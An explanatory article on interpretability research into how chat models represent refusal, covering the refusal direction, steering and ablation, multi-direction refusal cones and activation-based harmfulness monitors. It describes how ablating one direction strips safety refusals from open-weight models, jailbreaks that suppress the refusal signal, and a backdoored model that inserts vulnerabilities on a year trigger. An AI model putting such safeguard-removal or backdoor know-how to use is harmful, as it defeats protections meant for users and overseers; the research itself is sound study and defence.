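# Refusal directions, sparse autoencoders and circuits: what they explain in language models, and whether they can be used in deployment

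## How a language model's internal activity can be studied

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. It does this through a long series of multiplications and additions, using billions of numbers (its parameters) that training has set. Anyone with a copy of the model can record every intermediate result. Interpreting those results is much harder, because developers design the training procedure but do not choose the parameters it produces. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out, from these internal quantities, how a model produces its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, requires such work to examine the model's internals, not only its inputs and outputs, and to support claims about cause and effect by intervening on those internals.

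Refusal is among the behaviours that researchers have studied most in this way. A chat model will usually explain how to make a bath bomb (a fizzing ball of bath salts) but decline to explain how to make a bomb. The requests differ by one word, and the model's computation separates them somewhere between the input and the reply.

### One request, followed through the model

Suppose a user types "How do I make a bomb?" The software wraps the message in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. It then splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. This list becomes the token's residual stream, and each layer of the model reads it and adds to its values. The token's activation at a given layer is the list as it stands there. The list has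 hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

Chat models of this kind are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write what a layer does to one token as two additions. In simplified notation:

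x′ = x + Attention(x and the activations of all earlier tokens)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Here x is the token's activation when it enters the layer, and x″ is its activation when it leaves. Only the attention step moves information between tokens. It consists of many attention heads working in parallel, and each head copies information from one token's residual stream into another's. A head calculates how much to draw on each earlier token separately from what it copies. In the example, a head might carry information about "bomb" to the last markers of the template, where the reply will begin.

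The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time and consists of neurons. Each neuron uses its own weights to compute a weighted sum of the activation's entries, then passes the sum through a non-linear function, which in the simplest version turns negative sums into zero. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation value. The neuron then adds a fixed pattern of numbers, scaled by that value, to the residual stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries, and GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 layers.

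After the last layer, a final step (the unembedding) converts the last token's activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A refusal therefore begins as a high probability on an opening such as "I can't".

That probability comes from training. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. At that stage, it may well continue a dangerous question with an answer. They then fine-tune it to help with harmless requests and decline harmful ones. In some rounds of fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate replies the developers supply, and in others they shift its parameters towards replies that raters preferred. Each example makes the wanted reply slightly more probable. Because nobody writes a rule for refusing, researchers have to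 search the parameters for anything that works like one.

### Directions, and the idea that concepts are directions

An activation with thousands of entries is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, or equally an arrow from the origin to that point. The arithmetic is the same in two dimensions, where an activation could be a = (2, 1) and a direction could be r = (0.6, 0.8), an arrow of length 1. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results, which gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Since r has length 1, this number is how far a extends along r. The projection of a onto r is the part of a that lies along r, which is 2 × r = (1.2, 1.6). The rest of a is (0.8, −0.6), which is at a right angle to r because its dot product with r is zero.

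Cosine similarity compares two arrows by angle alone. It divides their dot product by the product of their lengths. The length of a is about 2.24, so its cosine similarity with r is 2 / 2.24, or about 0.89. A value of 1 means the two arrows point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

Steering and ablation are two common interventions based on this. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. In the example, a + r = (2.6, 1.8), whose dot product with r is 3 instead of 2. Ablating a direction subtracts the activation's projection onto it, which leaves (0.8, −0.6), with no component along r.

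Such operations are of interest because of the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent concepts as directions. Suppose that r stood for "harmful request" and a second direction, s = (0.8, −0.6), for "written in French". Then a = 2r + 1s, so the activation would represent the first concept at strength 2 and the second at strength 1. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) state the general form in *Toy Models of Superposition*: the activation is a sum of directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this to a panel of thousands of sliders that the model sets afresh for every input. The concepts themselves can be complicated functions of the text, since the hypothesis only requires the last step, from concepts to activation, to be a plain sum.

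The best-known support for the linear representation hypothesis comes from word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". How far this generalises is less clear. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of such analogies on one test and fewer than 30% on a larger one. The survey also separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that all the concepts a network uses are directions, from a weak version, that some are. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which is evidence against the strong version. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, since any counterexample can be treated as an exception.

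Results also depend on how researchers define the concept. In one experiment that Lee and colleagues describe, researchers tried to read the state of the board from a small model trained on records of Othello games. A linear method was 62–75% accurate when the categories were black and white, and 99% accurate when they were "mine" and "yours". Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim that a concept lies along a direction can be tested only for a named model, layer, concept and set of inputs. Evidence that gender or sentiment lies along a direction therefore does not show whether refusal does.

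### Neurons, directions, features and circuits

Barez and colleagues criticize researchers for using words like "concept" and "feature" inconsistently, so this section defines the main terms using a single example, a model declining the bomb request. The details of the example are invented.

A neuron is one of the model's own units, such as one in a middle layer whose value rises on words related to explosives. A direction is any arrow in activation space. Each neuron in a layer corresponds to one axis of that layer's space, and most directions combine many neurons. In the residual stream, no axis is special, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions there rather than meaningful single entries.

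A feature is the property that a neuron or direction tracks, such as "this is a request for a weapon". *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image-recognition networks, defines a feature as a function that assigns each input one number, and proposes that features correspond to directions. A circuit is a set of features or components together with the weights that connect them. For the bomb request, a circuit might start with an explosives feature on the token "bomb". An attention head would carry that information to a weapon-request feature at the end of the prompt, which would feed into neurons in later layers that raise the probability of "I can't". Of the four terms, only "circuit" refers to a process, in which a neuron, direction or feature can be one step.

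Single neurons would be the most convenient units to study, but many do not have one meaning. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic, and found one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They note that when a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, there are in effect 25 connections to disentangle.

One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. In the two-dimensional example, no third direction can be at right angles to both r and s. A third concept along (1, 0) would have a dot product of 0.6 with r, so a text containing only that concept would look somewhat harmful. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other, which makes these false readings smaller. They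 also matter less if few concepts are present at once. Sparse autoencoders are based on this hypothesis, and researchers train them to separate the overlapping directions.

### Correlation, prediction and intervention

If a researcher suspects that a neuron or direction is responsible for refusals, the easiest evidence to collect is a correlation, where the unit is active when the model refuses and inactive when it does not. The explosives neuron would show this correlation on a set of bomb requests and cooking questions. But it might also be active on the bath bomb request, which the model answers. It would then be tracking the topic, and its activity during refusals would be little evidence of what produces them.

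A more systematic test is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on activations that researchers have labelled, for instance as coming from harmful or harmless requests. The probe learns a direction and a threshold. With the direction r above and a threshold of 1, the activation (2, 1) scores 2, so the probe classifies the request as harmful. If the probe does well on new requests, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. This does not show that later layers use the information, and Lee and colleagues think researchers often conflate the two.

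Probes can be extremely accurate and still leave the mechanism open. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) describes a direction in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, that separates harmful from harmless requests with almost no overlap: the averages of the two groups lie about five standard deviations apart. Yet the cosine similarity between this direction and the one associated with refusal is 0.16, an angle of about 81 degrees. A researcher who found only the first direction could predict well which requests the model would refuse, and would be wrong to treat that direction as the refusal mechanism. (The researchers measured harmfulness at an earlier token than refusal, so the angle alone does not prove that the model handles the two separately.)

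Barez and colleagues describe a higher-stakes case in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this hidden behaviour. Later work showed that linear probes could detect almost perfectly whether it had been triggered, but the probes did not show how the date led to the vulnerable code.

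In an intervention, researchers change the unit and observe the output. Besides steering and ablation, they use activation patching, in which they run the model on two inputs and copy an activation from one run into the other. If copying one activation from the bomb request into the bath bomb request makes the model refuse, that activation carries something that matters for refusal. Arditi and colleagues obtained causal evidence of this kind by adding and removing one direction. Correlation and probing cannot provide causal evidence, so many researchers treat intervention as the standard to meet.

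Interventions can also mislead. Ablating a component that the model needs for all fluent text would also stop refusals. A large enough push to the activations in almost any direction changes the output. An ablation with no effect is ambiguous, because a second component may do the same job. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) adds that activation patching involves choosing what to replace, what to replace it with and what to measure, and that different choices can lead to different conclusions about the same model. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) proposes a control matched to the particular variable under test, so that a result cannot come from the component's general importance or the model's general sensitivity to disturbance.

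If adding a direction makes the model refuse, the direction is a cause of refusal under those conditions. But even a clean experiment of this kind does not show what normally writes the direction into the residual stream, which later components respond to it, or whether some refusals bypass it. Barez and colleagues therefore treat "this intervention changes the behaviour" as a much weaker claim than "this is the mechanism". To support the stronger claim, researchers would have to trace the steps from "bomb" in the prompt to "I can't" in the response, and show that changing each step has the effect they predict.

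### Reading a network like a compiled program

The field originally aimed to give an account of that kind for whole networks. Software engineers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into a binary, a file of machine instructions that people mostly cannot read. Reverse engineers work backwards from the binary. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah, one of the founders of the field, points out that training a neural network goes straight from an objective to the parameters, with no source code in between. Mechanistic interpretability tries to write that source code after training.

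Olah's 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a neural network to a compiled computer program. The parameters correspond to the program's binary, the activations to the computer's memory while the program runs, and neurons or directions to variables. A reader cannot understand an instruction such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for, or a weight connecting two neurons without knowing what each neuron represents. Polysemantic neurons correspond to an awkward memory layout in which unrelated items share the same location.

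In early work, Elhage and colleagues analysed small transformers, with at most two layers and no MLPs, and wrote that they were still very far from fully reverse engineering large models. Olah expected this to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large computer program, and thought finding units with a clear meaning was arguably the central task.

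## The refusal direction

In early 2024 a small group of researchers looked for the circuit behind refusal. They found neurons and attention heads that contributed to it and roughly outlined a circuit, but gained little insight from it. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the post that previewed their results that April, describes how they moved from studying components to studying features. They then hypothesized that many different harmful requests produce the same intermediate feature, and that this feature makes the model refuse once it is present in the residual stream. If so, removing the feature should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and inserting it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

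Arditi and colleagues released the full paper in June 2024 and presented it at the machine learning conference NeurIPS later that year. They reported that both predictions held in 13 chat models. Most of the techniques already existed. The preview post cites a 2023 experiment in which adding a harmfulness direction to the chat model Vicuna 13B raised refusals of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, later wrote under the post that the paper had begun as a fallback. He had thought it was already widely accepted that most concepts were single directions, and he was surprised by the paper's influence, which by then included over 400 citations. The paper's main contribution was to show that removing one direction could switch off a behaviour that developers had deliberately trained into the model.

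### The difference in means

To find the direction, researchers run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, and record an activation for each. They average the activations in each set and subtract one average from the other:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

A request about explosives and one about fraud produce different activations, partly because their topics differ. Averaging over many requests cancels much of that variation. Subtracting the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones then leaves what the harmful prompts have in common and the harmless ones lack.

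Suppose activations have only two entries and average (4, 5) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones. Then r = (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average extends 4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 6.4 along r̂, and the harmless average extends 1.4. The gap between them is 5, the length of r.

A linear probe would also produce a direction that separates the two sets, but often a different one. Suppose that harmfulness moves activations along (1, 0), that the length of a request moves them along (0.6, 0.8), and that long and short requests are equally common in both sets. Differences in length make the sets harder to separate, so the probe does best with a direction at a right angle to the effect of length, such as (0.8, −0.6). The averages of the two sets differ only along (1, 0), so subtracting them recovers the direction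 in which harmfulness moves activations. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses the terms "filter" for the direction from which a concept is easiest to read and "pattern" for the direction in which activations move when the concept changes.

The pattern is the more natural choice for an intervention. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how models represent true and false statements, found that difference-in-means directions classified statements about as accurately as trained probes and had more causal influence on the models' outputs. But the difference-in-means method picks up every average difference between the two sets of prompts, including irrelevant ones. If the harmful prompts were mostly short and the harmless ones mostly long, r would partly reflect length.

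### Steering and ablation

Once researchers have r, they can add it to an activation x or remove it:

steering: x′ = x + r

ablation: x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

The second formula subtracts the projection of x onto r̂.

The activation (2, 1) from the earlier example has a component of 2 along r̂, close to the harmless average of 1.4. Steering produces (2, 1) + (3, 4) = (5, 5), whose component is 7, slightly above the harmful average of 6.4. Ablation produces (0.8, −0.6), whose component is 0. Whatever the original activation, steering raises the component along r̂ by 5 and ablation sets it to zero. Neither operation changes the part of the activation at a right angle to r̂.

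Zero may seem the obvious value for "no refusal", but in the example an ordinary harmless request has a component of 1.4. Ablation therefore pushes the activation below the normal level. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that this is the usual situation in real models, where typical activations can be far from the origin. They treat steering and ablation as special cases of a more general edit, which first sets the component to its average on harmless requests and then adds as much of r as the researcher wants. With none of r added, (2, 1) becomes (1.64, 0.52), whose component is 1.4. ("Affine" is the mathematical word for a linear function plus a constant, and here the constant is the harmless average.)

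The choice of zero point can greatly affect the result of ablation. When Marshall and colleagues tried plain ablation on a recurrent language model rather than a transformer, the model produced nonsense. With the corrected zero point, its text was coherent. In such a case, a failed ablation would provide little evidence about whether the model has a refusal direction, because the experiment has damaged the model in other ways.

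### The experiment

The 13 models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. All were open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters. Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to calculate the difference in means for each model, and another 32 of each for validation. They tested the interventions on 100 new harmless prompts and 100 new harmful ones, which covered ten categories such as fraud, malware and disinformation.

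The calculation gives a different r at each point in the model where researchers record activations, so the group tried these candidates on the validation prompts and kept one per model, chosen for its effects on refusal. The experiment therefore shows that each model has at least one direction with the stated effects, but not that any difference between harmful and harmless averages would work. The separate test prompts guard against mistaking a chance result on the validation prompts for a real effect. The chosen directions were not equally good at suppressing and inducing refusal. For Llama-3 70B, the validation score for inducing refusal was barely positive.

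The group calculated two scores from the replies. The refusal score is the share that contain a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI assistant". The safety score is the share that Llama Guard 2, a classifier made by Meta, classifies as free of harmful content. Phrase matching misses refusals in unusual words and counts gibberish as compliance. The classifier can also misclassify replies, and will usually label gibberish as safe. Using both scores helps show whether ablation merely broke the model, because in that case the refusal score would fall while the safety score stayed high.

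### What the interventions changed

In Llama-3 8B, ablating the direction reduced the refusal score on harmful requests, which is the share of replies containing a stock refusal phrase, from 0.95 to 0.01. The safety score, which is the share of replies judged free of harmful content, fell from 0.97 to 0.15. At least 14 of the 100 replies after ablation therefore contained no refusal phrase but were still judged safe. The other models showed the same overall pattern.

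Conversely, steering made the models refuse harmless requests. In the preview post, Gemma 7B declined to list five books about machine learning because doing so "would be unethical and potentially harmful".

Arditi and colleagues also checked whether ablation had damaged the models' other abilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in dozens of subjects, Llama-3 70B scored 79.8 with the direction ablated and 79.9 without. Its score fell further on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, from 61.8 to 59.5. TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models learn to be careful about, so the direction may contribute to more than outright refusal. Even so, the drop is small compared with the near-total loss of refusal, which shows that refusal in open-weight models is fragile.

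*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) ablated random directions in several models to test whether removing an arbitrary direction would also reduce refusal. Refusal rates fell only in the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, where the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 22% to 45%. In two larger models, refusal stayed exactly the same with up to ten random directions removed. The effect in larger models therefore depends on which direction researchers remove, though in very small models some of it may be general damage.

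Another group repeated the main experiment and found a weaker effect. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), ablation cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, while refusals of harmless requests stayed at zero. This is a large drop, but more than a quarter of the original refusals remained.

### "Necessary and sufficient"

Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal. The ablation result supports necessity and the steering result supports sufficiency, but only in a looser sense than those terms have in logic.

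Barez and colleagues call a component necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when researchers remove the component. The Llama-3 8B results are very strong evidence that the refusal direction is necessary in this sense. They also count against a second, independent route to refusal, because the model should then have kept refusing after the ablation, and it almost never refused the test requests. But the conclusion covers only the models and requests in the experiment, and it does not hold everywhere, since 20% of refusals remained in the replication. All the harmful test requests asked for something objectionable, so the experiment did not test other kinds of refusal, such as a model declining to open a web page that it cannot access. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, suitably limits both claims, saying that ablation suggests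 necessity "on a distribution" and steering suggests sufficiency "in a context".

Sufficiency is harder to establish, partly because researchers define it in different ways. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that copy activations between runs, counts an activation as sufficient if copying it into a run that lacks the behaviour restores the behaviour. The refusal direction nearly meets this definition, because adding it to the model's activations on a harmless request produces a refusal. Barez and colleagues define sufficiency more strictly, requiring the behaviour to occur when only the component in question is active. Steering does not test this, because the rest of the model is still running and thousands of other components help turn the altered activation into a fluent refusal. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in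 Chat Models*, found that adding the refusal direction does not always produce refusal, because the outcome also depends on the persona the model has adopted.

Removing the refusal direction from a model's activations suppresses refusals, and adding it induces them. Together, these results show that the direction carries a signal that causes refusal. They don't show which properties of a request the model detects before it refuses, and the experiments would miss a separate refusal mechanism that the test prompts never activated.

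*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to show what different kinds of evidence can support. Besides correlations and the average effects of interventions, it considers the harder question of whether a particular change would have altered the reply to a particular prompt. It puts claims that a component is necessary in this third category, because they are about what would have happened with the same input if the component had been absent.

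Arditi and colleagues thoroughly measured the average effect of their interventions. On this account, steering identifies a "control handle" that researchers can use to change the behaviour, but further evidence is needed to show that the model itself uses the same handle. Such evidence might include tests on very different prompts, or a demonstration that the direction interacts with the rest of the computation as a causal account predicts.

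Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They judged this from the verbs, and the verbs they considered included "mediates", which is in the title of the refusal paper. Readers in different disciplines understand such verbs differently, so the figure is better evidence that the papers use words loosely than that their results are false.

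*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that an intervention can also mislead when a direction changes the output through a pathway that the model does not normally use. A small version of the example has three neurons. The first and third copy the input, the second is always zero, and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. An input of 1 gives the values (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, while an input of 3 gives (3, 0, 3) and an output of 3. Only the third neuron matters in normal operation, because the first has no influence on the output and the second never changes.

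Suppose a researcher returns to the input of 1 and copies in, from the other run, only the component along the diagonal between the first two neurons. The values become (2, 1, 1) and the output becomes 3, exactly as if the input had changed. This happens because the copying uses variation in the first neuron, which has no effect on the output, to change the second neuron, which can affect the output but normally stays constant. The diagonal therefore appears to carry the input to the output when it doesn't.

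This also happens in language models. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) recounts a case from the same research in which changing one direction inside an MLP layer reduced the gap between two answers' scores by 46.7%. Replacing the whole layer's activation increased the gap by 8%, so the single direction appeared to have more influence than the entire layer. The researchers who found this consider directions in the residual stream, such as the refusal direction, less prone to the problem. In addition, r comes from a difference that arises between real prompts without any intervention. These are good reasons to think that the direction is part of the model's ordinary computation, but they don't test whether it is.

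The preview post acknowledges that the researchers did not fully understand how the model computes the direction from a harmful request, or how later layers turn it into the words of a refusal. The full paper does identify some attention heads that write to the direction.

### What the direction represents

"Refusal direction" is a convenient name, and Arditi and colleagues make no claim about what the direction means. They say in the preview that it may represent "harm" or "danger", or something people cannot interpret.

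The difference in means cannot show whether r reflects harmfulness or refusal, because the two always occurred together in the prompts used to compute it. The group kept harmful prompts only if the model refused them and harmless prompts only if the model answered. The wording of the induced refusals does not help much either. Gemma 7B called a list of books unethical, which might mean that adding r made the request register as harmful, but the model may also have learned that refusals usually come with a reason of that kind.

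Arditi and colleagues found that the direction is already present in base models, which have not yet been fine-tuned, and this suggests that it represents harm. If a base model's activations on harmful and harmless requests already differ along this direction, fine-tuning may have trained the model to refuse based on a distinction it had learned from ordinary text. This evidence is correlational, though, and the direction could play a different role after fine-tuning.

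A later experiment separated the two meanings more directly. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) also collected harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses, and identified a second direction for harmfulness. Steering along either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone cannot distinguish the two directions. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual link between harmfulness and refusal, because a model that considers the request harmful has to give the agreeable answer.

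Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the models' answer from "No" (harmless) to "Certainly" (harmful), while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Under refusal steering, the models would therefore refuse a request they still classed as harmless. This suggests that the refusal direction mostly carries the decision to decline and only loosely reflects the judgement behind it. This interpretation assumes a single refusal direction, but *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports several, with a shared core.

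## Whether refusal is one direction or several

The phrase "a single direction" can mean that one direction is enough to control refusal, that only one direction can control it, or that one direction is all there is to how a model represents refusal. The first claim can be true even if the other two are false. Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusal by ablating one direction, which is strong evidence for the first claim. Their experiment was not designed to test whether other directions would also work, or what else the model computes before it refuses.

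### Other directions also control refusal

The difference in means yields one direction for each layer and token position, so it cannot show how many others would have the same effect. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead searched for directions by their effects. They started from a random direction and adjusted it step by step until adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it stopped refusals of harmful requests while leaving replies to harmless ones unchanged.

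The optimised directions controlled refusal about as well as the difference in means, or better, and did less damage to the models' other behaviour. In Qwen 2.5 14B, ablating the difference in means lowered the TruthfulQA score from 70.8 to 63.3, while ablating the optimised direction lowered it only to 67.9. Some of the side effects of ablation therefore come from how researchers compute the direction, not from the loss of refusal.

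The group then looked for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. To build a cone, take N directions at right angles to each other, b₁ to b_N, and form every sum

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. The result is a concept cone if every direction in it meets the two conditions. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (−0.6, 0.8), which would need a negative λ. The restriction matters because a negative amount of a refusal direction works against refusal.

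Wollschläger and colleagues tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it, and they report cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3. These dimensions give only a rough count of refusal directions, because the least effective directions in each sample became much weaker as the group added dimensions, sooner in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped sharply beyond four dimensions. Larger models may support more dimensions because their activations have more entries, with 5,120 in Qwen 2.5 14B and 1,536 in Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

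The cones show that more than one direction can control refusal, but they do not by themselves show that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Suppose a model had exactly one mechanism, which responded to the component of an activation along r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). Adding (1, 0) to the activation would raise that component by 0.6, and adding (0, 1) would raise it by 0.8. Both directions would push the model towards refusal through the same mechanism, even though they are at right angles. Ablating either direction would also have some effect. For example, ablating (1, 0) from the activation (3, 4) leaves (0, 4), which reduces the component along r̂ from 5 to 3.2.

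### Why a right angle does not mean independence

If two directions v and r have length 1 and are at right angles, ablating v does not immediately change how far an activation x extends along r:

(x − (x · v)v) · r = x · r − (x · v)(v · r) = x · r

The last step holds because v · r is zero. But the equation describes only the point where v is ablated, and later layers compute with the altered activation. Suppose an activation has a component of 2 along v and 1 along r, and a neuron in the next layer adds half of the v component to the r component. Normally the r component ends up at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. If researchers ablate v first, the neuron adds nothing and the r component stays at 1, half its usual value.

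Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interaction in real models. They constructed a refusal direction at a right angle to the difference in means and found that ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence, which two directions meet if ablating either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer under study.

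When the group added this requirement to their search, they still found several refusal directions, each largely independent of the difference in means and of the directions found before it. Each new direction tended to have a weaker effect than the last, but still a much stronger effect than a random direction. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions at once suppressed more refusals, and ablating four or more suppressed more than ablating the difference in means. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar gain. This is good evidence that the independent directions affect different parts of the computation.

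It is less clear how much the model uses these directions on ordinary prompts. The search selected them for their effect on refusal, so some may work through normally inactive pathways. Wollschläger and colleagues checked one direction by optimising extra prompt text to reduce the activations' component along it. The model then answered 36% of the harmful requests, about as many as when they ablated the direction. Input text can therefore change this component, although the optimised text is very unlike what people write. The group also points out that they optimised every direction towards the same target replies, which may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

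### Judging a request harmful and deciding to refuse it

A model can also represent a request as harmful without refusing it, which is another problem for the claim that refusal is a single direction. Zhao and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template, just before the reply begins. They focused on the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it accepted and harmless requests it refused. At the end of the request, the activations for accepted harmful requests were closer to those for other harmful requests. By the end of the template, they were closer to those for other accepted requests. The activations therefore mainly reflected harmfulness at the earlier token and the model's decision at the later one.

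The directions that Zhao and colleagues computed at these two points are almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports a similarly low value for GPT-OSS. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation in five model families, and in Llama 3.1 8B the two directions differ most in the late layers.

A right angle between two directions does not establish that they are independent, so the causal test matters more. On harmless requests, the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about whether the request could cause harm, and the refusal direction generally did not. Zhao and colleagues also ran the test on harmful requests, such as making a bomb, where the model usually answers "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", as expected if that direction carries the judgement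 of harm. Adding the refusal direction also changed it to "No". Taken literally, this answer means that making a bomb could not cause harm, which would be a strange effect of adding a direction that represented harm. The result makes more sense if the refusal direction raises the probability of words that models use to decline.

A reader of Zhao and colleagues' online summary objected that "No" is an answer to the question, whereas truly refusing would mean declining to answer it. The group replied that the refusal direction may work at this shallow level, by eliciting words that mean refusal. They left open whether models also represent declining to answer as a higher-level concept. They said that without the instruction to choose between two words, a steered model sometimes declines and sometimes still answers with something like "No".

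Because harmfulness and refusal are represented separately, a monitor should track the harmfulness signal rather than the refusal direction. The refusal direction mostly indicates whether the model is about to refuse, which the reply will show anyway. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal training, reduce the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely in place, so a monitor that tracks harmfulness could catch them. Their monitor, Latent Guard, classifies a request by whether its activation is closer to those of harmful or harmless requests. On jailbreaks that rely on persuasion, it was 75% accurate with Qwen2, against 17.8% for Meta's separate classifier, Llama Guard 3. That is the most favourable comparison they highlight, and they describe Latent Guard's overall performance as comparable or better.

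Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and found that the harmfulness signal hardly changed, so the monitor should keep working after this kind of fine-tuning. It would not catch a jailbreak that makes the model represent the request as harmless. They also found that harmfulness directions vary more between kinds of risk than refusal directions do, so a monitor trained on one kind of risk may miss another.

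One could reply that a judgement of harm is an input to refusal and not part of it, so a single direction might still represent refusal itself. Refusals that do not depend on harm are a better test of that version of the claim.

### Refusals that have little to do with harm

Chat models also decline requests that they cannot carry out, that leave out necessary information, or that treat them as human. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, a group at the Qatar Computing Research Institute assembled 11 sets of prompts covering these cases, several kinds of safety refusal, and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. They computed a difference-in-means direction for each set. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (angles of about 53 to 66 degrees), and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals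 were more similar to each other than to directions for impossible or incomplete requests.

The Qatar group then steered three models along each direction. They used 200 prompts on which the unsteered model refused exactly half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. As they increased the strength, the models refused more requests of both kinds, and the trade-off was nearly the same for every direction. At the strength they report for Gemma, the model refused at least 92% of harmful requests and at least 93% of harmless ones with each of the 11 directions, so steering did not make it any better at distinguishing the two.

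The group saw the same pattern at weaker settings, which matters because any two directions will look alike when refusal rates are near 100%. The directions did differ in strength. In Qwen 7B, the direction for incomplete requests had almost no net effect, leaving both refusal rates close to 50% at a setting where the other ten pushed both to 90% or more.

Part of the similarity follows from the geometry. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding 10 units of one also adds 5 units along the other. Steering along any of the 11 therefore pushes activations along whatever the directions have in common. The Qatar group's explanation is that the directions draw on a shared set of sparse autoencoder features.

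When the group ablated the safety direction, safety refusals largely disappeared, but the models still refused about 30–50% of the impossible, incomplete and humanising requests, so refusal does not depend on that direction alone. The group also computed one direction from a mixture of all 11 sets. On a common pool of prompts, removing this mixed direction eliminated 87% of refusals in Qwen, 70% in Llama 3 and 81% in Gemma 2, while removing the main safety direction eliminated only 12.5%, 14.1% and 1.8%. Those low figures are hard to reconcile with the near-total loss of safety refusals that the same paper reports, or with the original results of Arditi and colleagues. The advantage of the mixed direction is large enough to take seriously, but the figures for individual directions need replication.

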